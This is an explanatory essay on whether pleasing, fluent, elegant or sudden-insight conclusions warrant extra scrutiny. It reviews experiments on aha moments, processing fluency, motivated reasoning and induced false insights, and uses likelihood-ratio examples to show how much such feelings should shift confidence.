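# When pleasing or elegant conclusions should trigger more scrutiny

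## What makes a conclusion pleasing, and why could that matter?

People judge whether a claim is true partly by how it feels to think about it. A conclusion is easier to believe when it comes with a sudden feeling of certainty, reads smoothly, unites scattered facts in one simple idea, or is welcome news. These feelings often deserve a fair amount of trust, but they also accompany mistaken conclusions.

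In 1978, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people whether homicide or stomach cancer kills more people. Stomach cancer was about five times as frequent, as Reber and Unkelbach (2010) recount in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. But newspapers report far more homicides than stomach cancers, and more vividly, so homicide comes to mind at once, with examples, and the matter feels settled. Someone who answers "homicide" is drawing on those reports, but the answer would feel much the same if it rested on death statistics.

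### Four kinds of appeal

An aha experience is the sudden feeling of having understood or solved something, usually with pleasure and certainty. In 2012, while waiting to go to a concert, the mathematician Yitang Zhang had an idea and "immediately knew that it would work". He spent several months verifying it, and it became a celebrated result about the gaps between prime numbers. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen tell this story in *The Eureka Heuristic*, along with one about John Nash, another mathematician. When asked why he had believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, Nash said that his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him the same way as his mathematical ones, "so I took them seriously". Nash had schizophrenia, which makes his case extreme, but milder cases are common enough to have a name. A false insight is an aha experience that accompanies a wrong answer.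 Laukkonen and colleagues regard the aha experience as a good sign on the whole, but they call it the "insight fallacy" to conclude from an aha that an idea is true, rather than probably true.

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in or recalls information. Clear type increases it, and so does having encountered the same sentence before. In an experiment that Schwarz (2018) describes in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, people read instructions for an exercise routine. Those who read them in a hard-to-read font expected the routine to be demanding, while those who had an easy font were happy to try it. The first group mistook the effort of reading for a sign of how hard the exercise would be. Schwarz thinks people are generally very sensitive to ease and difficulty but bad at telling where they come from. A text may be hard to read because the reader is tired, the light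 is poor or the argument is incoherent. Only the incoherence is a reason to doubt the text, though coherent material does tend to be easier to follow than material that contradicts itself.

An elegant theory or explanation accounts for much with little, or has a striking symmetry or unity. Newton's mechanics is the standard example, since three short laws of motion and a law of gravitation explain falling apples, tides and the motion of planets. Philosophers sometimes use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and complexity of a theory's hypotheses, from parsimony, which concerns the number and complexity of the things it postulates. A theory can be elegant in this sense without being parsimonious, since a theory with one compact equation may postulate countless unseen worlds. Many scientists treat elegance as more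 than a convenience. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Schwarz quotes, believed that "you can recognize truth by its beauty and simplicity".

A conclusion can also please people because they want it to be true. This depends on what they stand to gain or lose, so the same claim can be welcome to one reader and dreadful to another. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a drop of saliva on a test strip would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that green meant illness and others that it meant health. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped for green stared at it much longer before accepting the result, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

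A wish can also change which evidence people look for. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, propose that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of a claim they dislike. The first question is easy to satisfy, because almost any claim has something in its favour. To test the idea, they had 44 students fill in a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly the strength and volatility of their emotions. Each student then considered a hypothesis about a group of monks and rabbis, for example that everyone low in lability had died early. Four cards stood for four of these men, each with the man's lability on one side and his age at death, early or late, on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the student had to choose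 which two cards to turn over to test the hypothesis.

The right choice is "low" and "late death", since only a man who was low in lability and died late could refute the rule. The "early death" card is tempting, but nothing on its back could refute the rule. Among students whose own type the rule did not link to early death, 10% picked the right pair, compared with 46% of those whose type it did. A follow-up that used a threatening stereotype instead of early death found the same pattern. The study is small, and it is better evidence that disliking a conclusion improves people's reasoning than that liking one worsens it, because only about 10% of people normally solve this kind of puzzle. But it suggests that most of the students who failed were able to find the refuting card and lacked a reason to look for it.

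These kinds of appeal are easy to confuse because they often occur together and partly reinforce one another. Schwarz argues that people conflate beauty and truth because they judge both partly by fluency, the ease with which their own thinking flows. Some psychologists treat the aha experience itself as a burst of fluency, when a hard problem suddenly becomes easy. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that fluency fully explains the experience. It does not obviously account for the relief, the drive to act, or why some insights barely register while others are deeply moving. Andrew Wiles, for example, fought back tears on camera when describing how he finished the proof of Fermat's last theorem. More recently, *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) proposes that people who report an aha are making an inference from several cues at once, including the speed of the answer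 and the pleasure of having one.

Still, the qualities that make a conclusion pleasing can occur separately. A theory printed in a dreadful font is less fluent to read but keeps its symmetry. A patient may have an aha experience on hearing a diagnosis that explains years of odd symptoms, yet desperately wish it were false. This matters for checking because changing the font won't correct for a reader's hope that the conclusion is true.

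### Confidence, accuracy and the likelihood ratio

Confidence is how sure someone is, accuracy is how often they are right, and calibration is how well the two match. A person who is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 90 right is well calibrated. If they get only 70 right, they are overconfident. Someone who gets 95 right while feeling only 60% sure of each answer is very accurate but badly underconfident. So occasional errors don't show that a person trusts a feeling too much unless we also know how much they trusted it.

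Researchers measure how well people judge their own memory and understanding by asking for a prediction and then giving a test. Wiley and Miller note that people can be quite good at predicting what they will remember but are generally much worse at judging whether they have understood a text. This is partly because ease is a decent cue to memory but a poorer one to understanding.

The likelihood ratio determines how much a pleasing feature should raise confidence in a claim. It is how much more often the feature appears in true claims than in false ones. Suppose that 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones have some pleasing feature, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40/30, or about 1.33. Among 200 claims, half of them true, 40 true claims and 30 false ones would have the feature, so 40 of the 70 pleasing claims, or 57%, would be true. Someone with no other evidence should therefore become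 slightly more confident on finding the feature, moving from 50% to 57%. To justify 90% confidence, the feature would have to be nine times as common among true claims as among false ones.

The starting point matters as well. The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

If only one claim in five is true to begin with, the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 to 3, so a pleasing claim from that pool has a 25% chance of being true. Even a much stronger sign of truth can leave a claim probably false if few claims are true to begin with. Reber and Unkelbach report a reviewer's calculation that supposes one in a thousand possible statements is true, a third of the true ones feel fluent, and one in a thousand of the false ones does. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, but a fluent statement is still false three times out of four.

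Reber and Unkelbach reply that people judge only the statements they meet, and that most of those are true. They assume for simplicity that repetition makes a statement fluent whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio among the statements a person has already met is exactly 1. The chance that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements in what that person has heard. On this argument, fluency is a good guide only for people who mostly hear true statements. Reber and Unkelbach give sensible reasons to think that most people do, chiefly that speakers tend to say what they believe, but they concede that nobody has directly counted how many of the statements people hear are true.

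A likelihood ratio can also change. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that people who want to mislead have an advantage in making their ideas feel clear, because they don't also have to get things right. His examples include conspiracy theories. In our example, suppose skilled persuaders raise the share of false claims that are pleasing from 30% to 40%. A pleasing feel is then no evidence either way. At 50%, the ratio drops to 0.8, and a pleasing feel, though as strong as before, becomes mild evidence against the claim.

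### Information and weight

Most disputes about pleasing conclusions concern either whether a conclusion's appeal carries information about its truth, or whether people give that appeal more weight than the information deserves. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, makes the same distinction for simplicity, separating the problem of why a simpler theory should be more believable at all from the problem of how heavily simplicity should be weighed against other considerations.

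A pleasing feature can be a genuine sign that a conclusion is true and still make people overconfident. In the example with 40% and 30%, a person whose confidence jumps from 50% to 90% on seeing the feature is responding to real evidence but overreacting badly. The evidence doesn't justify 90%, but ignoring it would throw away a little information.

McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, gave people problems with one correct answer and an open-ended task with many acceptable answers. Stronger aha experiences, or feelings of sudden insight, went with better performance on both, so the feeling was some evidence of quality. But on the open-ended task, the strength of the aha predicted people's own ratings of their ideas far more strongly than it predicted objective ratings, so people treated the feeling as better evidence than it was.

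People can also rely too little on familiarity. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach use as a benchmark, students called about 59% of repeated statements true. The statements came from a set that was half true and half false, so repetition was no guide to truth and any reliance on it was too much. But suppose 90% of repeated statements were true. People who called 60% of them true, regardless of which ones were, would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), whereas people who believed every repeated statement would be right 90% of the time. An experiment that removes the usual link between familiarity and truth can therefore show that people rely on familiarity, but not whether they rely on it too much in everyday life.

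### What scrutiny costs

Scrutiny here means time and tests spent trying to find an error, such as turning over the "late death" card or Zhang's months of verification. That time could have gone to another claim, and nobody can scrutinize everything. The essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* gives the example of house-hunting. A buyer looks at one house after another, adjusts what they are hoping for, and at some point decides they have seen enough. The search is never complete, so something has to make the buyer stop.

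Nguyen suggests that in everyday thinking, people often use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop inquiring. They keep going while they are confused and move on to more pressing matters once things seem clear. This is reasonable for busy people, but it means they will stop looking for an error when the mistaken conclusion feels clear. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge their models by how well they predict. Nguyen grants that this may suit science, which can pursue a question over generations, but thinks it is too demanding for people who have to make a decision by this evening.

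If a check always finds any error, checking all 200 claims in the earlier example lets no falsehood through. Someone who accepts the pleasing claims without checking them makes only 130 checks, but accepts 30 falsehoods along with 40 truths. Whether skipping those 70 checks is worth holding 30 false beliefs depends on how much effort a check takes and how much damage a false belief would do.

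## How often is a flash of insight correct?

Zhang's idea before the concert worked. So did one that Laukkonen and colleagues recount from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was instantly certain of a solution as he stepped onto an omnibus. Stories like these can't show how often flashes of insight are right, because people seldom retell the ones that failed. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) measured this with puzzles, where an experimenter can count the failures too.

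### Insight against analysis

The solvers in the four experiments were college students, according to Scientific American, and one experiment had 38 of them. Together, the experiments used four kinds of puzzle. In a compound remote associate, the solver sees three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and has to find a fourth that makes a compound with each ("apple"). A rebus represents a phrase through the arrangement of words or pictures. The other two kinds were anagrams and degraded images of objects that the solver had to name.

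Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, a press release from one author's university, describes experiments with between 50 and 180 puzzles each and 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. Solvers pressed a button as soon as they thought they had the answer, said it aloud, and then reported whether it had come by insight or by deliberate, step-by-step thinking.

On the word puzzles, 94% of the answers that solvers attributed to insight were correct, compared with 78% of those they attributed to analysis. On the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%. Insight answers were much more accurate on both kinds of puzzle, but on the visual puzzles they were only as accurate as analytic answers on the word puzzles, and more than one in five were wrong.

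Most of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of the puzzles. If solvers called half their answers insights on both kinds of puzzle, 86% of all answers to the word puzzles would be right, and the insight label would be about 2.6 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, only 60% of answers would be right, but the label would still be about 2.4 times as common among right answers. The feeling of insight would be nearly as informative on the visual puzzles, and insights there would be wrong more often because more of the answers were wrong overall.

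Other laboratories have found the same advantage many times. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) cites a collection of studies with effect sizes from 0.56 to 2.63, which is moderate to very large. But the researchers who collected those studies did not find the effect in their own visuo-spatial puzzles.

The absolute accuracy of insights varies much more than the headline figures suggest. Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Insight and the selection of ideas*, calculate from Salvi's data that people who have an insight are right 92% of the time. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, about 430 people attempted three kinds of word puzzle. On compound remote associates, 63% of their insight answers were correct, against 38% of their analytic ones. On another kind, the figures were 38% and 19%, so insight answers were twice as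 likely to be right as analytic ones but were still wrong more often than not. It isn't clear why results for compound remote associates differed so much between laboratories. Harder items would lower accuracy, and so would a greater willingness to guess.

### Guessing against the clock

Salvi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the kinds of mistake each way of thinking allows. Someone who works through a puzzle step by step has partial results as the deadline approaches and can use them to guess. If the guess is wrong, it is an error of commission. Insight seems to be all-or-nothing. People solving anagrams, for instance, can report little partial information before the whole word appears. A solver who is still waiting for an insight when time runs out therefore gives no answer. This is an error of omission, which doesn't lower the accuracy of their insights.

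Part of insight's advantage in accuracy comes from last-second guesses by people solving analytically, and it might shrink if nobody had to hurry. Salvi and colleagues found that analysis produced more wrong answers relative to timeouts than insight did. Otto reports that 34% of the word-puzzle answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the quicker ones. On the visual puzzles, 72% of the late answers were wrong. Most of the late mistakes were analytic, and in one experiment solvers made more than twice as many late errors by analysis as by insight.

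This account also changes what the percentages mean, because they cover only the answers people gave. A solver who answers 20 of 50 puzzles and gets 18 right scores 90%, while one who answers all 50 and gets 35 right scores 70% despite solving nearly twice as many. John Kounios, who co-wrote the study, advises people who need a breakthrough to wait for an insight rather than settle for an idea from analysis. The accuracy figures can't support that advice by themselves, because they leave out the puzzles for which no insight came.

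### Which comes first, the insight or the certainty?

In these experiments, participants label their own answers as insight or analysis after giving them. They may call an answer an insight because they are sure of it, and call it analysis when they are less sure. Certainty would then explain both the label and the accuracy, and the results would not show that insight is a better way to think. Some experimenters make this problem more likely by telling participants that an aha includes being fairly confident of a solution without having to check it.

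Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, raise a related difficulty with the choice of puzzles. Researchers have long designed "insight problems" to give people an aha when they find the correct answer, so a puzzle only counts as an insight problem if the aha is linked to accuracy. Webb and colleagues accept that the link is robust but say its causal direction is unclear.

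*Insight Is Not in the Problem* also found a link between feelings of insight and correct answers on problems that people are supposed to solve by ordinary logic, at least among participants with good English. But the results don't show whether the feeling merely accompanies correct answers or reflects a way of thinking that produces them.

There is also direct evidence that circumstances affect whether people call a solution an insight. In the experiment behind *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, some solvers received a correct hint that they could not report having noticed. The hint multiplied the odds that they would call a solution an insight by 1.87, and solvers were less likely to call slower solutions insights. Both results fit Wiley and Miller's proposal that people infer an aha from cues such as speed.

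Laukkonen and colleagues recorded insights as they happened by having solvers squeeze a dynamometer, which measures grip strength, as soon as they felt an aha. Answers that came with a squeeze were more often correct, and those with a stronger aha were more likely to be correct than those with a weak one. Solvers also unintentionally gripped harder during more intense insights, and this force helped predict accuracy too. The immediate response makes it unlikely that solvers gradually became confident in an answer and then called it an aha, though people can also become sure of an answer very quickly.

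Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to check an idea. Even if an aha is only sudden certainty, the answers that come with it can still be right 94% of the time on easy word puzzles. But it would then be a mistake to count the aha and the certainty as separate reasons to believe an answer.

### What the feeling might be tracking

In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two ropes from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The ropes were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were close to giving up, Maier casually set one rope swinging. Many of them soon tied an object to a rope, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. When asked how they had thought of this, they said it had just dawned on them or was the obvious thing to try next.

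When people can't observe the thinking that led to an idea, they can't review its steps before deciding whether to trust it. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that people use the aha experience instead, a mental shortcut that is usually good enough, which they call the Eureka heuristic. In their account, a person unconsciously combines the facts, experiences and beliefs they have gathered about a problem until a solution suddenly comes to mind with an aha. The strength of the aha depends partly on how well the solution fits what the person already knows, and the person takes a strong aha as a sign of a good solution.

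On this view, an aha is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Poincaré had decades of mathematical knowledge that a new idea could fit or clash with, while a beginner's aha in the same subject would be worth little. The account may also help explain the high scores on word puzzles, since adult speakers have a lifetime of practice with compounds like "pineapple". It also predicts failures, because an idea can fit false beliefs perfectly. Experimenters can produce false insights by giving people misleading cues.

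*Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (*Cognition*, 2026) proposes that people working on a problem also predict how long they will need, and that an aha occurs when they finish much sooner than expected. In this theory, the aha feels good for the same reason that an unexpectedly large reward does, and it is a sign to people that they are more capable than they had realized. Two large preregistered experiments found the predicted link between aha experiences and these prediction errors.

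Becker, Wang and Cabeza (2024), in *Surprise!*, describe how Dubey and colleagues tested the idea in a 2021 preprint with the same title as the *Cognition* article. People saw an anagram for one second, estimated how long they would take to solve it, up to three minutes, then solved it and rated their aha from 1 to 7. Someone who expected to need 90 seconds and took 20 had a prediction error of 70 seconds. Larger errors went with stronger ahas, but Becker and colleagues point out that differences in the anagrams' difficulty may have confounded the result.

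Their own experiment controlled for solution time and measured the parts of the aha experience separately. Each of 39 people saw 60 compound remote associate puzzles for two seconds each and rated how likely they were to solve them. They later attempted the same puzzles and rated each solution for suddenness, certainty, surprise and pleasure. The less likely they had thought they were to solve a puzzle, the more the solution surprised them. Certainty and pleasure showed no such relation, and the less expected solutions felt slightly less sudden.

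This matters because certainty and pleasure were associated with correct answers, while correct answers were on average slightly less surprising than wrong ones. If the result holds up, exceeding one's own expectations explains the surprise in an aha moment, but surprise is a poor reason to believe the answer. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the study, with only 39 people, could have missed a weaker link to pleasure or certainty.

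### Ideas without an answer key

Everything so far concerns convergent tasks, which have one correct answer that someone can check. A divergent task, such as thinking of a plot for a novel, has many acceptable answers and no immediate test. The Eureka heuristic gives some reason to expect insights to be less reliable on divergent tasks, since there may be no right answer for the solver's knowledge to fit.

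McGuinness and colleagues first looked at diaries that Gable, Hopper and Schooler had collected for a 2019 study. Every evening for two weeks, 45 physicists and 53 professional writers received an emailed survey asking for their most creative idea of the day, whether it had felt like an aha moment, and how creative they thought it was. Six months later, the researchers sent them their own descriptions to rate again, and 94% did so. The 2019 study had combined the two professions and found that ratings of aha ideas fell more over time than ratings of other ideas. McGuinness and colleagues separated the professions, treating physics as mostly convergent work and writing as mostly divergent. The average ratings were as follows.

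| Ideas | That evening | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers' aha ideas were the only group whose ratings fell. Writers rated them 1.12 points above their other ideas on the same evening, but only 0.26 points above them six months later. The physicists' gap narrowed only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues call the writers' early enthusiasm an "Aha! glow".

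The paper has some numerical slips, though none affects the overall pattern. It describes the rating scale as 1 to 7 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, but an average of 5.07 is possible only on the longer scale. In its statistical tests, the paper also reports a fall of 0.38 for the writers' aha ideas and a rise of 0.48 for their other ideas, while the averages give a fall of 0.48 and a rise of 0.38. The two figures were probably swapped in the tests, since the paper's other comparisons agree with the averages.

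A more serious limitation is that the physicists and writers rated the creativity of their own ideas. Nobody checked whether the physicists' ideas were correct or asked an editor about the writers' plots. A physicist may have grown fonder of a wrong idea, and a writer may have tired of a good one after working on it for six months. A good mood that evening could also have made people rate an idea higher and be more likely to call it an aha, although that wouldn't explain why only the writers' ratings fell.

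The physicists were also younger, at about 35 on average, and mostly men, while the writers were about 50 and roughly half of them were women. Physicists sometimes invent theories, which is hardly a convergent task. The comparison rests on a single sample, because McGuinness and colleagues left out a second diary study that had only 27 physicists and a shorter follow-up.

### Cheese, bricks and tin cans

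The second study by McGuinness and colleagues avoids several of these problems, because the same people did both kinds of task and the researchers scored the results. They recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of 100. The convergent task was a set of 30 compound remote associates, in which people had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They had 30 seconds for each and were told to guess if necessary. For the divergent task, they had to think of five creative uses each for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box.

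After every answer, people rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. They also rated their confidence in each word-puzzle solution, or the creativity of each use, from 1 to 5. Two judges independently rated the uses without seeing the participants' own ratings. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the strength of insight and the quality of the answers, where 1 would mean the two always rose together and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

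The average correlation between insight and quality was 0.59 on the word puzzles (convergent) and 0.16 on the uses (divergent). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in quality that insight accounted for, about 35% on the puzzles and 3% on the uses. On the puzzles, each extra point of insight nearly doubled the odds of being correct, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 66%.

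When a person felt a stronger insight about one use than about another, the judges tended to rate that use as more creative, although McGuinness and colleagues had predicted no relation. But each extra point of insight went with a rise of 0.27 in people's ratings of their own ideas and only 0.08 in the judges' ratings. The judges may have used less of their scale than the inventors did, which would somewhat exaggerate the difference.

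The feeling was also useless for comparing different people's ideas. People who generally had stronger insights rated their own ideas more highly, but the judges found those ideas no more creative than anyone else's. So a person with three ideas for using a brick might reasonably start with the one that gave the strongest aha, but in a meeting, the fact that one colleague is the most excited about their own idea is no reason for the others to prefer it.

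Disagreement between the judges can't explain much of the gap between 0.59 and 0.16. Creativity scores are less exact than right and wrong answers, but the judges' combined ratings had a reliability of 0.85, and the standard correction for that raises 0.16 only to about 0.17. Both judges may still have missed the same merits.

The instruction to guess on the word puzzles is a bigger worry. Someone who types a random word as time runs out knows it is a guess and will report no insight, and the answer will nearly always be wrong. Such answers make the aha feeling look like a good sign of correctness, when people may only be recognizing their own guesses. Inventing a use for a brick has no equally obvious way to fail. It is probably still harder to judge one's own work on the divergent task, but the fourfold difference shouldn't be treated as a general fact about human psychology.

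McGuinness and colleagues think the good feeling that comes with an insight may be useful even when it misleads. A novelist can't find out for months or years whether an idea will succeed, and may need some unearned confidence to keep going. In the diaries, people reported more inspiration and self-confidence on days when they had an aha moment. The paper also concludes that they spent more time on creative work on those days, but the averages it reports show less time. These are all correlations, and being inspired may make an aha moment more likely.

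In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) had 64 students solve word puzzles and also list members of categories, such as fruits or green things. The students rated the strength of each aha from 1 to 5. The researchers expected stronger ahas for the puzzles, but they were no stronger than those for the lists. Listing green things is very different from writing a novel, but if the result extends to other open-ended work, people can't use the strength of an aha to tell whether they are solving a puzzle or inventing a plot, and have to ask whether anyone could check the answer.

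Even a task with a checkable answer may be very different from a 15-second puzzle. Webb and colleagues note that almost nothing is known about how accurate people's political, philosophical and religious insights are outside the laboratory. They say that calling accuracy a characteristic of insight is like calling safety a characteristic of cars without knowing the context.

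## Can a feeling of insight make a false claim seem true?

In the experiments so far, people had an aha about the answer they were judging. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether the feeling can also make a claim seem truer when the insight has no bearing on it. They gave 300 people general-knowledge statements with one scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea".

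### Solving a word and believing a sentence

*Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which each person saw 26 statements, half true and half false, each containing a scrambled word. People had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, and if they failed, the experimenters showed them the answer. They then reported whether they had felt an aha moment and rated how true the whole statement was. They solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an aha moment on 39% of trials.

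Participants rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram than when they had failed. Ratings were higher still when the solution came with an aha moment. Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.629 when people had an aha. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.629 means that a random rating from the higher set would be higher than one from the lower set about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

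Someone who reads that the Cocos Islands belong to "idnionsea" and suddenly sees the word "Indonesia" is right about the word, but the claim is false because the islands belong to Australia. The experimenters scrambled words in both true and false statements, so solving one doesn't help anyone tell which statements are true, and its likelihood ratio is 1. Laukkonen and colleagues think people feel a burst of certainty about the word and mistake some of it for a sign that the statement is true. Psychologists call this kind of mistake misattribution.

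The idea came from research on memory. In the first experiment in Dougal and Schooler's *Discovery Misattribution*, students studied 60 words and then tried to solve anagrams of those words and of 60 new ones. After seeing each solution, they said whether the word had been on the list. They said yes to 56% of the words they had solved and 42% of those they hadn't. They were no worse at telling old words from new when they had solved the anagram, but they were more likely to call both kinds old. Very easy anagrams, with only the last two letters swapped, had much the same effect as hard ones, so ease alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

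### Free will and the pursuit of justice

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) examined claims that, unlike those about the Cocos Islands, nobody can settle by looking them up, such as "It is useless to pursue justice". The researchers recruited two samples of 1,500 people in the United States and used the second to repeat the experiment.

Some participants saw a claim with its last word missing, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", above the anagram "oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to find "illusion". They then saw the finished claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and then reported whether they had felt an aha moment. The other participants only rated the finished claims. The average ratings were as follows.

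| Claims | First sample | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram (separate group) | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram, no aha | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram, with an aha | 7.21 | 7.34 |
| Solved anagram, no aha | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Solved anagram, with an aha | 7.28 | 7.29 |

The middle of the scale is 6.5, so ratings of the claims with an aha went from about neutral to slightly towards "true". They rose by 0.86 points in the first sample (d = 0.23) and 0.82 in the second (d = 0.25). A random rating from a trial with an aha would be higher than one from a trial without an aha only about 57% of the time.

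If we read the scale as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 12 as 100%, the first sample's ratings rise from 49% to 56%, which is what evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 would justify. The participants weren't stating probabilities, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests they treated an irrelevant feeling as weak evidence.

The table also shows that people rated claims higher after working on an anagram even when they reported no aha, by 0.60 points in the first sample and 0.30 in the second. Perhaps finishing a sentence oneself makes it more convincing, or perhaps people had ahas too faint to report. The two groups also weren't quite comparable, because the researchers excluded people who had solved no anagrams or had no ahas. This left 443 people in the first sample's anagram group and 807 in the other group.

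Prior beliefs might instead explain the link between ahas and higher ratings. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the word "illusion" more easily because the sentence leads them to it. They would then be more likely both to have an aha and to call the claim true, even if the aha didn't change their mind. The same could happen to someone who already believes that the Cocos Islands are Indonesian. Laukkonen and colleagues checked that the most believable claims didn't attract more ahas than the least believable ones. That is reassuring about differences between claims, but it doesn't address differences between people reading the same claim.

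### Ten seconds later

A second experiment, with 1,564 people, is a better test because everyone solved anagrams, with hints, and was randomly assigned an order of events. One group worked on the anagram with the unfinished claim on the screen, as before. Another solved it without seeing the claim, waited ten seconds, and then read and rated the claim. Two more groups rated claims before solving any related anagrams.

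The average rating was 6.94 in the first group, 5.98 in the group with the delay, and 5.97 and 5.90 in the two groups that rated first. Solving the word with the claim in view added about one point (d ≈ 0.5), while solving it ten seconds earlier added almost nothing. Prior agreement can't explain this gap, because random assignment should have given each group a similar share of people who already agreed.

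It is less clear that the aha was responsible. On trials without an aha, people still rated claims 6.60 when the anagram and claim appeared together and 6.02 after the delay, so a good part of the gap doesn't depend on a reported aha. Ratings were a further 0.94 points higher with an aha in the first group, but only 0.18 higher in the delay group. Misattribution would explain that pattern, but so would the rival explanation, because people who couldn't see the sentence couldn't use their opinions to guess its last word. Among correctly solved anagrams, the effect of an aha didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

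Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight and the claim have to coincide for the effect to occur. But unlike the first group, the delay group both waited ten seconds and solved the anagram without the claim in front of them. Leaving the claim on the screen and then making people wait would show which difference mattered. Dougal and Schooler found that a delay between solving an anagram and judging the word weakened the memory version of the effect, so timing is plausibly part of the answer.

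The paper's participant counts are also unclear. It reports excluding 329 of the 1,564 people and analysing 676, which leaves 559 unexplained. The four group sizes it lists also add up to 559, so they may be counts of people who dropped out. The published statistics fit groups of about 169, or 676 in total. If so, more than half of the participants are missing from the analysis, and uneven losses could have left the groups less alike than random assignment would have made them.

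### Gardeners and danger

In these studies, people could solve the anagram correctly even when the sentence was false. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, tried to give people an aha moment about a wrong solution by getting them to think about a theme and then showing them letters that looked like a word from that theme.

In one experiment, participants first studied ten words about gardening, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". They later saw the letters of ENDANGER arranged to look like GARDENER, which has the same length and most of the same letters. Suppose the letters were GADNERNE. Someone thinking about gardens may quickly see "gardener", but that word has two Rs and the string has only one. The only correct answer is "endanger".

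Each list came with four anagrams in random order: the lure, a word from the list, an unlisted word on the same theme, and a random word. In the first experiment, 150 psychology students went through six lists with no time limit on the anagrams. They had false insights on 37% of the lures, compared with 7 to 9% of the other anagrams.

Part of the reason is that the lures were hard. In one of the two sets of materials, people solved only 4% of them. But the lures also made wrong answers more likely to feel like insights. People had an aha moment on more than 40% of the lures they failed to solve, compared with about 15% of the random words they failed to solve.

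The second experiment, with 150 online participants, tested the effects of the theme and the resemblance separately. Some participants studied random words instead of a themed list, and some saw lures whose letters were in a random order. With both the theme and the resemblance, the rate of false insights on lures was 24%, compared with about 2% on the other anagrams. The rate on lures was 12% with only the theme, 7% with only the resemblance and 9% with neither. The differences among those last three rates could be due to chance, so it seems that both the theme and the resemblance are needed to increase false insights.

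The Eureka heuristic would predict this, since a wrong answer could fit the gardening words. Still, using the theme was a sensible strategy, because two of every four anagrams belonged to it. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that people consciously reasoned this way, partly because conscious reasoning shouldn't produce an aha. That argument depends heavily on assumptions about where ahas come from, which the experiment was supposed to help explain.

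People felt false insights a little less strongly than correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, false insights averaged 5.81 and correct ones 6.12 in the first experiment, and 5.43 and 6.06 in the second. These differences are so small that someone who rates an insight at 6 can learn very little from the rating about whether the insight is correct.

The high rate of false insights depends on how well the experimenters designed the task to mislead people, so it doesn't show how often false insights happen elsewhere. The procedure also made errors hard to catch. The anagram disappeared as soon as people pressed the space bar to say they had an answer, and they could type the answer only after that, so they couldn't check it against the letters.

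### Are some people easier to fool?

There was some reason to expect people prone to psychosis to have more false insights. The philosopher Rob Sips, whom Laukkonen and colleagues quote, described an "accelerating stream" of aha moments during a psychosis that wrecked Sips's view of the world. In *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) gave 200 people a version of the anagram task and several questionnaires and tests.

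False insights were unrelated to schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild symptoms of psychosis. They were also unrelated to how much people enjoy thinking, how far they trust their intuition, and how well they do on the Cognitive Reflection Task, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. The last result is the most surprising, because people also had to resist a tempting answer to avoid the lures.

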